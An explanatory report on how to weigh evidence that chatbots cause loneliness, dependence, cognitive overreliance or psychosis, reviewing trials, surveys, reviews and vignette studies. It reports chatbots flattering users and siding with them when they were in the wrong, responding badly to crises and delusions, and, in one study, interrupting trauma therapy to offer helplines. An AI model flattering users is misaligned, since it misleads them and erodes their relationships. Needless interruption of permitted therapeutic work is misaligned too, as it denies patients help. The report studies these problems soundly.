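# Evidence standards for claims about the psychological harms of conversational AI

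## What is being claimed and how to state it so that it can be tested

Conversational AI, commonly called a chatbot, is software that people talk to by text or voice and that runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. The term covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Researchers, doctors and journalists have blamed chatbots for making people lonelier, more dependent and less able to think for themselves and, in rare cases, for delusions and suicides. Other researchers, and some of the companies that sell chatbots, credit them with relieving loneliness and distress. Evidence standards are rules for deciding how far to believe either kind of claim.

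Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, cite surveys in which 12% of US teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. With that many users, harms too small to notice in any one person may add up across the population, and thousands of people may experience harms that are too rare to appear in any experiment.

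### Three families of claims

Claims about loneliness and wellbeing concern how people feel and how much company they keep. For example, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some adults in France to hold at least one personal conversation a day with a generative AI tool for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 people, half in each group. At the end, those who had the daily conversations reported more loneliness, lower life satisfaction and more depressed mood, and they ate more dinners alone.

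Claims about thinking and learning concern what people can still do after the chatbot is taken away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 354 people fifteen fraction problems. They randomly assigned 191 of them an AI assistant that would provide solutions on request, while the other 163 worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. The people who had lost their assistant did worse on these than those who had worked alone, and gave up more readily.

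Claims about severe psychiatric harm concern delusions, mania, self-harm and suicide. Researchers mostly study them by starting with patients and looking back for chatbot use. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms, such as delusions, in 28 patients, or 0.013%. Lee (2026) warns in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean account of the study, that the count may be too low because doctors who never ask about chatbot use don't record it.

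A month of conversation, a short set of fractions and three years of hospital notes do not add up to one verdict on chatbots.

### The research terms

The weakest evidence that chatbots cause loneliness comes from surveys that question people only once. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes an online survey of nearly 3,300 people by researchers in Hamburg. Those who regularly chatted with an AI about everyday life often felt lonelier and more isolated than those who did not. Chatbots may have caused the loneliness, or lonely people may have gone looking for someone to talk to (reverse causation). A third factor, such as a divorce or a move to a strange city, may also have led to both the chatting and the loneliness (a confounder). Researchers cannot separate these explanations with a survey of this kind, however many people answer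 it.

In a panel study, researchers question the same people several times without assigning what they do, so they can at least see what came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* is a panel study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over twelve months. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, the order was reversed, and people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Even a clear order of events would not rule out confounders. For example, someone may lose a job in March, start using a chatbot in April and feel lonely by June, with the job loss causing both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

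Randomised trials deal with confounders by assigning people to conditions at random, so the divorced, the shy and the newly unemployed end up in roughly equal numbers in each group, even if nobody asked about them. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the conditions or from chance. The French study and the fractions study are both trials of this kind. Such trials still have problems, because participants know whether they have a chatbot, some ignore their instructions, and some drop out.

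Because researchers measure wellbeing on many different scales, they convert differences to a common unit. The standardised effect size, often written *d*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with chatbots for three weeks. Those with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, and those with a neutral one at 5.70. The difference is 0.19 points and the standard deviation was about 0.95, so *d* is 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve and we draw one person at random from each group, the person with the neutral chatbot will be more satisfied about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

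A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers construct a 95% interval so that, if they repeated the study many times, 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to charity. People who first discussed it with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, and people with no adviser gave £30.40. The interval for this £4.60 gap, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about £10 less to £1 more for the ChatGPT group. It includes zero, so the researchers report no significant difference, but it also includes a cut in donations of about a third. The result is therefore much weaker than a finding of no difference, though readers who want reassurance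 about chatbots tend to treat the two as the same.

Preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses and planned analysis, made before the researchers see the data. If a study measures twenty unrelated outcomes and there is no real effect, about one will look significant by luck, and researchers who haven't committed to their main outcomes in advance can report only that one. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan*, dated 3 January 2026, Fréget, Reshef and Senik specified their main outcomes, the subgroups they would examine and how they would correct for testing many outcomes at once. They also recorded two opposite predictions, that daily conversations might help people work through their worries or might keep them ruminating. They calculated that with 8,000 people completing the study, they could expect to detect an effect as small as about 0.06 standard deviations.

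### The five parts of a testable claim

A claim is testable when it specifies the group of people, the kind of use, the comparison, the outcome, and the time period. For example, the French finding is that adults from an online survey panel in France who were told to hold at least one brief personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice reported more loneliness after 28 days than similar adults who carried on as usual.

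Every phrase in that claim is needed. "Told to" is included because a person assigned a daily conversation is in a different position from someone who turns to a chatbot on a bad night. "Carried on as usual" is included because some French adults were already using AI. The 28-day period is included because nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over a year.

Headlines omit most of these details. In May 2026, The Star published *Lonely?* (2026) under a headline claiming that talking to a chatbot will just make readers lonelier. In the trial it covered, students who texted a chatbot became about 2% less lonely, and students who texted another student became about 9% less lonely. In August, PhillyVoice published *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), about an analysis of conversations from more than 1,000 people who had chosen for themselves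 to use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Twelve days later, Osmonbekov reported on the French trial. The three studies addressed different questions, but the coverage gave much the same message about each.

"Chatbots make people lonely" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | Compared with what | Study that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users are lonelier than other people | People who do not use chatbots | A one-off survey |
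| People whose chatbot use rises become lonelier afterwards | People whose use stays level | A panel study |
| Starting daily personal conversations with a chatbot raises loneliness | Carrying on as usual | A randomised trial that assigns the conversations |
| Giving up chatbots makes regular users less lonely | Continuing to use them | A randomised trial that assigns abstinence |
| A chatbot relieves loneliness less than a person does | A human conversation partner | A randomised trial with human partners |
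| One design of chatbot leaves people lonelier than another | The other design | A randomised trial of both designs |
| Chatbots isolate a small group of people at special risk | Similar people without chatbots | A study that recruits that group |

The answers can differ without contradicting each other. A chatbot might relieve loneliness slightly more than spending the evening alone, but less than talking to a friend. Lonely people might be more likely to use chatbots even if chatbots have no effect on them. Writers go wrong when they use evidence for one claim to support another, most often by citing a survey of who uses chatbots as proof of how chatbots affect people.

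### Design effects and adoption effects

Two of these comparisons are especially easy to confuse. A design effect is the difference in outcomes between using one kind of chatbot and using another, as in the MIT–OpenAI trial, which assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT. An adoption effect is the difference in outcomes between using a chatbot and doing whatever the person would otherwise have done. The argument over flattering chatbots is largely about which of these effects the evidence concerns.

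Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. The best-known experiments on it are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models without human participants, classifying the models' replies to existing texts, many of them from Reddit. The texts were 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful or dubious acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 quarrels, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

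For the advice requests, the researchers compared the models' replies with answers from Reddit users and professional columnists. Humans endorsed what the advice-seeker had done, or proposed to do, 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, or roughly 87% against 39%, because the paper's chart plots it as a difference from the human rate. Articles such as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported the overall figure, 49%, as "49 percent more likely", which understates the gap if the figure is in percentage points. The rate for advice requests covers only replies that took an explicit stand, which for the typical model meant 885 of the 3,027 requests, although the pattern held when the researchers also counted the vaguer replies.

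Three preregistered randomised experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint of the same paper) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They turned away 881 of the 1,713 people they had recruited because those 881 could not recall a conflict close enough to one of four set types.

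After the live chats, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75). In the imagined quarrels, the effects on willingness to repair were two to three times as large. People also trusted the approving chatbot more and were more inclined to return to it. Participants gave these ratings minutes after a chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

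In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin, who writes about AI and persuasion, accepts that the experiments measure the effect of more flattery compared with less. He objects to readers treating this as the effect of chatbots on people's lives. Someone who has fallen out with a sister would normally call a friend or brood alone, rather than consult Reddit or a chatbot instructed to condemn them. A friend may well flatter more than the disapproving chatbot did, and perhaps more than the approving one. Choosing the wrong comparison can therefore make a benefit look like a harm, or the reverse. Tappin likens the problem to a drug that looks good compared with a placebo but useless compared with the existing treatment.

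The point about Reddit applies to the opening test of the 11 models, which used human answers as the baseline. It doesn't affect the randomised experiments, which didn't use a human baseline. They randomly assigned some participants to receive approval, and those participants became more sure of themselves. Meng (2026) accepted that causal link in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* that raised questions about method. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng's team replied that no single human baseline fits, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, editor, assistant and outside opinion. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel because users often take chatbots to be neutral, and paid online workers gave similar judgments. They left open how friends and family would compare.

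Maier and colleagues have since compared ChatGPT with live human advisers. ChatGPT affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, so the argumentativeness of Reddit users cannot explain the whole gap. But these advisers were also strangers online, only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human, and the conversations were about a donation rather than a marriage. There is still no comparison with a sympathetic friend.

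The condemning chatbot is a more serious weakness. Without a neutral condition, nobody can say how much of the one-point gap came from flattery raising people's ratings and how much from condemnation lowering them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues did build a neutral chatbot, using a second pass of the model to remove affirming language. Compared with it, the flattering version still lowered satisfaction with social life, by the *d* of 0.20 worked out above. But in a separate 1,099-person experiment on quarrels, a single conversation with the flattering version did not make people blame the other person more than the neutral one did. Blaming the other person is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but this result is a reason to think condemnation may have caused part of the gap in the *Science*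 experiments.

None of this measures an adoption effect, which requires letting people do whatever they would do without a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Loneliness fell in the fourteen-day group relative to the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, *p* = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100), and time spent with others in person rose. Most participants (84.4%) used AI chiefly for productivity, and some reported asking other people for help instead of asking the software. This design comes much closer to answering Tappin's question, although the effect of giving up a familiar tool for two weeks may not be the reverse of the effect of starting to use one.

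The alternative also varies from person to person. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbot advice on health and relationships, those who valued the chatbot's affirmation often had no comparable support from people, and so had no candid friend as an alternative to the chatbot.

### Average effects and vulnerable minorities

Trials report average effects, which can be negligible even when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose daily chatbot conversations make one person in 100 lonelier by a full standard deviation, which is a large change, and don't affect the other 99. Average loneliness then rises by 0.01 standard deviations. The French trial, one of the largest so far, could reliably detect a change of 0.06, and a trial would need about 300,000 people to detect a change of 0.01.

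Psychosis is even rarer. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reported that the 28 Vanderbilt patients were about one in 7,700 of the people receiving mental health care there, and that 61% of the 28 were in a first episode of psychosis. A trial of the general public would include almost no one like them.

Researchers can test whether an effect differs between subgroups within a trial. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether flattery had a larger effect on people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, and found no such difference. Cheng and colleagues saw effects across demographic groups and personalities, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary survey participants and mild outcomes, but it does not rule out that some people are at special risk. Neither team set out to recruit people with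 psychotic illness. Subgroup tests also have low statistical power. To detect a difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample, a trial needs about four times as many people as it needs to detect an overall effect of the same size.

Doctors cannot always identify vulnerable people beforehand. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who became manic and delusional over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. A single case shows that this sequence can occur, but not how often it does or whether the man would have stayed well without the chatbot.

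### Results belong to a model and a date

Cheng and colleagues tested the 11 models between March and August 2025. They used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that drew a public backlash for being "overly sycophantic". Versions with the same product name therefore differed in the behaviour under study. Ibrahim and colleagues were still using the November 2024 version in early 2026, while Maier and colleagues used ChatGPT-5.5.

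The 51% figure describes particular models, so researchers have to measure it again for each new one. The finding about how approval affects people should hold for longer, because the effect depends more on the reader and the text than on the software. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues labelled identical replies as coming from a human or from an AI, and the label made no significant difference to how people judged themselves. Still, new features can change people's exposure. The chatbots in the three-week trial started every conversation afresh, and an assistant that remembers six months of someone's marital quarrels may have effects that a three-week trial could not detect.

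Tests of a model in isolation can mislead even about the version tested. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question directly to ChatGPT-5.5, it allocated the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In live conversations where the same model suggested a sum, the average was £36.70, almost exactly the same as the human advisers' average. The French participants used whatever tool they liked, so their result remains relevant when any one version is replaced, but it cannot be used to identify which chatbots caused the harm.

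## How much of the literature is frameworks and how much is experiment

More articles argue that chatbots could cause psychological harm than test whether they do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of both kinds. A scoping review surveys the published research on a subject without pooling the results into a single estimate.

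The team searched five databases in September 2025, ran a second search in early November, and published in August 2026. They found 3,137 records and kept 119 articles that dealt with chatbots running on large language models and focused on harm to mental health, whether measured or only proposed. After reading the articles, they sorted them into five categories.

### The five categories

Thirty-two articles are general conceptual works, meaning editorials, theoretical papers and narrative reviews with no new data. Together they name 22 kinds of harm. Thirteen articles raise data privacy, twelve raise false information, nine raise sycophancy, and one raises the problem of having too many chatbots to choose from. Diel and colleagues call this work speculative because it doesn't establish how often any of the harms occur or how severe they are. The counts show only how many articles raise each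 concern, so a higher count isn't stronger evidence that the harm occurs.

Another 29 articles concern people who use chatbots for mental health support. Most are vignette studies, in which researchers send scripted messages to a chatbot and rate the replies, with no real user affected. Diel and colleagues conclude that chatbots can respond badly to someone in crisis, but that nobody has studied whether the bad replies cause harm. The one survey among these articles suggested that harmful content rarely affected regular users.

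Fifteen articles cover cognitive overreliance, the loss of skill that may follow when people leave mental work to a chatbot. The reviewers consider this the best-supported harm because a few experiments found worse performance after chatbot use. But results on critical thinking conflict, and nobody has studied the long-term effects.

The largest category, with 36 articles, covers emotional dependence and related problems. Researchers have found many correlations between dependence and loneliness, anxiety or depression, but they have run almost no experiments and rely on questionnaires that nobody has checked against clinical judgment. The remaining seven articles are about "AI psychosis", a term journalists and researchers use for delusions that appear or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. Diel and colleagues describe this research as largely speculative.

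### Eight to one

The reviewers also labelled each article by its design. The table adds up their labels, with similar designs grouped together.

| Design | General | Support | Overreliance | Dependence | "AI psychosis" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual work | 32 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| Vignette study | 0 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Survey or correlational study | 0 | 1 | 6 | 22 | 0 | 29 |
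| Panel study | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interviews, forum posts, case reports | 0 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 21 |
| Patients' conversations with chatbots | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Review of other studies | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Quasi-experiment (no random assignment) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiment | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| All labels | 32 | 33 | 17 | 40 | 7 | 129 |
| Articles | 32 | 29 | 15 | 36 | 7 | 119 |

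Conceptual works outnumber experiments eight to one, with 40 conceptual works (32 + 2 + 6) and 5 experiments (1 + 3 + 1).

About a third of the 119 articles are conceptual works, and about 4% are experiments. Roughly 60% are neither, and most of those are vignette studies, interviews and surveys.

The overall ratio also hides large differences between topics. On overreliance there are three experiments and no purely conceptual articles, while on "AI psychosis" there are six conceptual articles and no experiments. It would be a mistake to dismiss a claim about learning because the field has few experiments, or to believe a claim about delusions because the field has some.

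### How far to trust the count

Some articles received more than one label, so there are ten more labels than articles. In the support category, for example, 29 articles have 33 labels. This barely affects the ratio, because all 32 general works and all seven psychosis articles have one label each. Only the two conceptual articles on dependence could also appear in another row.

A more serious problem is that the reviewers sometimes disagreed about what to include. Three raters screened the records from the first search and disagreed on 78 of them (2.43%). That low rate is not very reassuring, because most of the records were obviously irrelevant. Two raters who each rejected 98% of records at random would still agree about 96% of the time.

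Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would give 96% agreement and the raters reach 98%, kappa is 0.02 divided by 0.04, or 0.5. Diel and colleagues report a kappa of 0.44, which they describe as moderate, and note that kappa tends to be low when nearly every record gets the same answer, as happened here.

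In 43 of the 78 disagreements, the raters disputed whether an article was mainly about harm. These articles were typically conceptual pieces that also discussed benefits, so the number of conceptual works is the less certain half of the ratio. With twenty fewer conceptual works, the ratio would be four to one, and with twenty more it would be twelve to one. The raters would have had to exclude 35 of the 40 conceptual works for their number to equal that of the experimental works.

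The number of experiments also depends heavily on Diel and colleagues' decision to leave out studies that were mainly about benefits, even if those studies also discussed harms. This makes sense for a map of the literature on harm, but it removes many randomised trials, because people who run trials of therapy chatbots usually hope to show that they work. Those trials could also detect harm, such as a rise in depression. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog article, describes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) of 39 randomised trials of chatbots. On average, depression and anxiety fell slightly more with a chatbot than without one, but 35 of the trials had a high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew whether they were talking to a chatbot. Diel and colleagues warn that their review cannot show whether the harms of chatbots outweigh the benefits.

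The review also did not appraise the quality of the studies it included, some of which were preprints that had not been peer-reviewed. An experiment with a handful of students therefore counts the same as one with a thousand adults.

The review is also inconsistent about randomised trials. Diel and colleagues write in their limitations section that they identified none, yet in the category on dependence they cite the MIT–OpenAI randomised trial of 981 participants and count it as an experiment. They may have meant that no trial tested a clinical harm such as diagnosed depression, but anyone who read only the limitations would think that no researcher had ever randomly assigned people to chatbots and looked for harm.

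Finally, the count was published nine months after its last search. Four experiments came out in 2026, after that search: the French loneliness trial, the three-week trial of flattering chatbots, the trial in which people gave up AI assistants, and the experiment with fractions. Including them would raise the number of experiments from five to nine. Researchers have also kept publishing conceptual work, so the current ratio is unknown.

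### Sixteen per cent of what?

In an earlier review, *Charting the evolution of artificial intelligence mental health chatbots* (*World Psychiatry*, 2025), Hua and colleagues addressed a similar question about chatbots meant to help. They sorted 160 studies published between 2020 and 2024 into three tiers of testing. SmarterArticles describes these as bench testing of whether the software works technically, pilot feasibility testing of whether people will use it, and clinical efficacy testing of whether their symptoms improve.

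According to the summary in *Cloze* (2026), a paper about an open platform for chatbot research, chatbots running on language models accounted for a negligible share of new studies before 2023 and 45% in 2024. Only 16% of the studies of these chatbots tested clinical efficacy, and 77% were still at an early stage of validation. Among studies of older rule-based chatbots, which follow scripts, 50% tested efficacy.

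That gap exists partly because rule-based chatbots had been around for years, while researchers had had little time by the end of 2024 to run and publish trials of the newer kind. The 16% also doesn't measure results, since a study that tests efficacy may find none. A shortage of efficacy tests leaves the benefits unproven, but it doesn't show that the chatbots do harm.

The figure has since changed meaning. The abstract of *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) gives it as "16% of LLM-based chatbot interventions". Most readers will take "interventions" to mean treatments or products, and conclude that about one therapy chatbot in six has been clinically tested. The paper later describes the figure correctly as a proportion of studies. SmarterArticles traced the slip back to Hua and colleagues' review.

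The share of studies that test efficacy can be much larger than the share of products that have been tested. Suppose there are 100 therapy chatbots on the market and researchers have published 25 studies, covering five of them. If four of those studies test efficacy, all on the same chatbot, then 16% of the studies test efficacy but only 1% of the products have been tested for it. No one has counted the true share of products, but it is probably well below 16% because most commercial chatbots never appear in an academic journal.

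A reader can catch this kind of error by finding the paper where a percentage first appeared and checking what it is a percentage of. Some later authors have done so. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, correctly cites the 16% as a share of studies. Three of the 27 studies were randomised trials, and 18 had no control group.

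Other reviews also found few tests on people. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* covers 55 papers on language models in mental health care. Of these, 37 examined whether the technology could do a task, 14 were reviews, editorials, opinion papers or online surveys, and four measured effects on treatment. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* covers 132 studies, of which only 36 involved human participants using the software as clients. Half of those 36 had 42 participants or fewer, and only ten had a control group. The reviews used different rules, so their percentages should not be averaged.

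### What a framework is good for

A framework here means a proposed account or classification of how chatbots could cause harm, presented without data testing it. Many of the 40 conceptual works offer one, but others are editorials that only list concerns.

Diel and colleagues built their own framework for dependence. Roughly, a lonely or anxious person turns to a chatbot for relief, comes to treat it as a person, bonds with it, grows dependent on it, and then withdraws further from other people. The framework is useful because it breaks a vague worry into steps that researchers can test separately. For instance, they could give some people a chatbot with a human name and personality and others a plain one, and see which group becomes more attached.

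In a panel study of 3,843 adolescents that Diel and colleagues cite, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. These results fit the start of the framework's chain but do not support the idea that dependence goes on to damage mental health. Without the framework, researchers might have reported both results simply as a "link" between dependence and poor mental health.

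Problems arise when people cite a framework as if it were a finding. Each link in a framework's argument may sound reasonable, but the whole account is true only if every link holds. If there are four links, each with an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 24%. A detailed account is often more persuasive than a vague one, even though each added detail is another thing that could be wrong.

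Researchers also use the word "framework" for a checklist of what to test before releasing a chatbot. Suhas BN and colleagues propose one with five checks, including whether a chatbot follows a recognised therapy and whether it invents medical claims. There are now many of these checklists, and *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* proposes a framework for organising them. A checklist can improve future studies, but publishing one adds no evidence about whether chatbots harm people.

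### What a vignette study can and cannot show

One of the best-known vignette studies is by Moore and colleagues (2025), *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. The chatbots they tested responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive messages and did worst with delusions. Sixteen licensed therapists given the same scenarios responded appropriately 93% of the time, according to the trade publication DHInsights.

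Studies like this are fast and cheap, and they put nobody at risk. Researchers can send the same message to a dozen chatbots, or to the same chatbot before and after an update, and compare the replies. They can also test how chatbots respond to messages about suicide, when it would be unethical to run the experiment on people at risk. A single piece of dangerous advice is enough to show that a chatbot's safeguards can fail.

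Vignette studies have not shown how many people come to harm. That depends on how often people send messages like the ones tested, how often the chatbot replies badly, and how often a bad reply makes someone worse. A vignette study measures only how often the chatbot replies badly, and only to messages that the researchers wrote. As Diel and colleagues point out, a real user might recognise a bad reply and ignore it.

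Tests of chatbots can also understate the risk to users. Researchers usually start a new conversation for each message, whereas a real user may have months of chat history that changes how the chatbot responds. Diel and colleagues note that the quality of replies deteriorates over several messages in the same chat. A chatbot that passes a test of single messages may therefore still respond badly in a long conversation.

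The results also depend on what the raters count as a good reply. Suhas BN and colleagues gave four language models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma in which patients revisit a frightening memory in detail. In the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, partly because they interrupted the exercise to calm the patient or offer crisis helplines. In a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal strangers, offering a helpline would usually raise a chatbot's score. The raters were also language models, and the study involved no patients.

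Some researchers have software play the patient. Suhas BN and colleagues cite one such simulation, in which 34.4% of interactions with popular character chatbots led to "psychological deterioration". The researchers who ran it measured this with standard psychiatric scales, including a depression questionnaire, but they applied the scales to simulated users rather than people. The figure may help developers compare chatbots, but it is not an estimate of how many people get worse. It's easy to mistake for one when it appears in an abstract without the word "simulated".

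*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a safety evaluation of the mental health chatbot Ash, combines published test messages with conversations from actual use. It argues that test messages cover only some of the situations that matter and may not resemble how people really write. Researchers can use real conversations to estimate how often dangerous exchanges occur. To learn how those exchanges affect people, they would still need to follow the users afterwards and compare them with similar people who had no such exchange.

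### Why experiments are scarce

Researchers most often cite ethics as the reason for not running experiments. No ethics committee would approve a trial that assigned suicidal people to a chatbot expected to make them worse. Diel and colleagues say that randomised trials of harm are often not ethically feasible. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of language models in mental health, also lists legal and privacy obstacles to running trials in clinics.

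This explains the lack of experiments on psychosis better than it explains why only one of 36 articles on dependence was an experiment. Researchers can study milder harms by assigning a short daily conversation, as in the French trial, or by asking regular users to stop for two weeks. They can also add measures of harm to trials of therapy chatbots, with rules for stopping if participants get worse. Many trials lack basic precautions. In *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, only 18% of studies had a safety protocol for detecting risk, and 16% had one for potentially harmful content.

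Another obstacle is that a trial can take more than a year to plan, run and publish, and by then the company may have replaced the chatbot. Even vignette studies go out of date quickly, and Moore and colleagues limited their conclusions to models similar to those of April 2025. An editorial or a set of scripted messages takes far less time, so rapid change in the technology makes them a larger share of the literature.

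The companies that make chatbots control much of what researchers need. They hold the conversations, decide when models change, and don't have to tell anyone which version a person was using. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, all but one of which tested closed models without giving enough detail to identify the version, so no one can properly repeat them. *Cloze* describes the software that researchers use to run such studies as improvised and often inaccessible to others, which also makes replication harder.

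Companies publish some findings of their own. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress, but Diel and colleagues note that the figure comes from the company's internal classifiers and that nobody outside the company has verified it. Claims of benefit have the same weakness, since company employees with a financial stake ran several of the studies supporting therapy chatbots (*Engagement-Optimized Care*, 2026). The paper adds that results from those purpose-built products do not extend to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which had no clinical testing before people began using them for support.

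## Whether the scales measure what they are named after

Most of the studies described so far measured loneliness, mood or dependence by questionnaire. Researchers add up or average the answers and name the resulting score, and headlines repeat the name. But a score called "AI dependence" may mostly reflect how useful someone finds ChatGPT.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a scale's scores. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people and 20% from noise, such as misread questions or a bad morning. Researchers usually estimate it with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For items with similar spreads,

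alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of items. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. If *r* is 0.3, ten items give an alpha of 0.81 and three items give 0.56. Short scales save time, but they are usually noisier.

Validity is the degree to which a scale measures what it is named after. A questionnaire called "Intelligence" that asked ten questions about height would be very reliable but wouldn't measure intelligence. Nearly every paper reports alpha, a measure of reliability, because it takes seconds to calculate. Establishing validity takes much more work. Researchers have to show that the items cover the concept and that scores correlate with the things they should be related to. If the name sounds like an illness, they also have to show that clinicians diagnose it in high scorers.

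### Loneliness, depression and wellbeing

On the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, people rate how often they lack companionship, feel left out or have someone to turn to. The items avoid the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves.

Researchers often use shorter forms. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) measured loneliness with three items, and the MIT–OpenAI trial used eight. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) names the eight-item form but cites a paper validating a six-item one.

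The scale is older than modern chatbots, and one statement in its eight-item form is about being able to find companionship when you want it. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may agree with that statement, and so score as less lonely, without spending any more time with other people. The lower score could be real relief or a measurement error, depending on what we mean by loneliness.

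Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring human contact separately. On the Lubben Social Network Scale, people report how many relatives and friends they hear from at least monthly, how many they can confide in, and how many they can call on for help. By the end of the month, participants in the MIT–OpenAI trial were less lonely but also socialized less, which would seem contradictory if the two scales measured the same thing.

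The PHQ-9 is the most familiar questionnaire for depression. People rate how often nine symptoms, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of being better off dead, have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of up to 27. Its developers compared the scores with diagnostic interviews and found that a score of 10 or more correctly identified 88% of people with major depression and wrongly flagged 12% of people without it.

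Even with a cut-off this good, a positive result is not a diagnosis. If 50 people in a sample of 1,000 are depressed, the cut-off will flag 44 of them along with 114 who are not. A trial can still use the PHQ-9 to compare groups, since random assignment should make false alarms about equally common in each. Trials can also compare groups using wellbeing scales such as the WHO-5, which has five statements about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life.

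### Replacing "smartphone" with "AI"

Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. To measure it, researchers often started from a questionnaire about something else. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, 20 of them on college or university students, and traced where the questionnaires came from.

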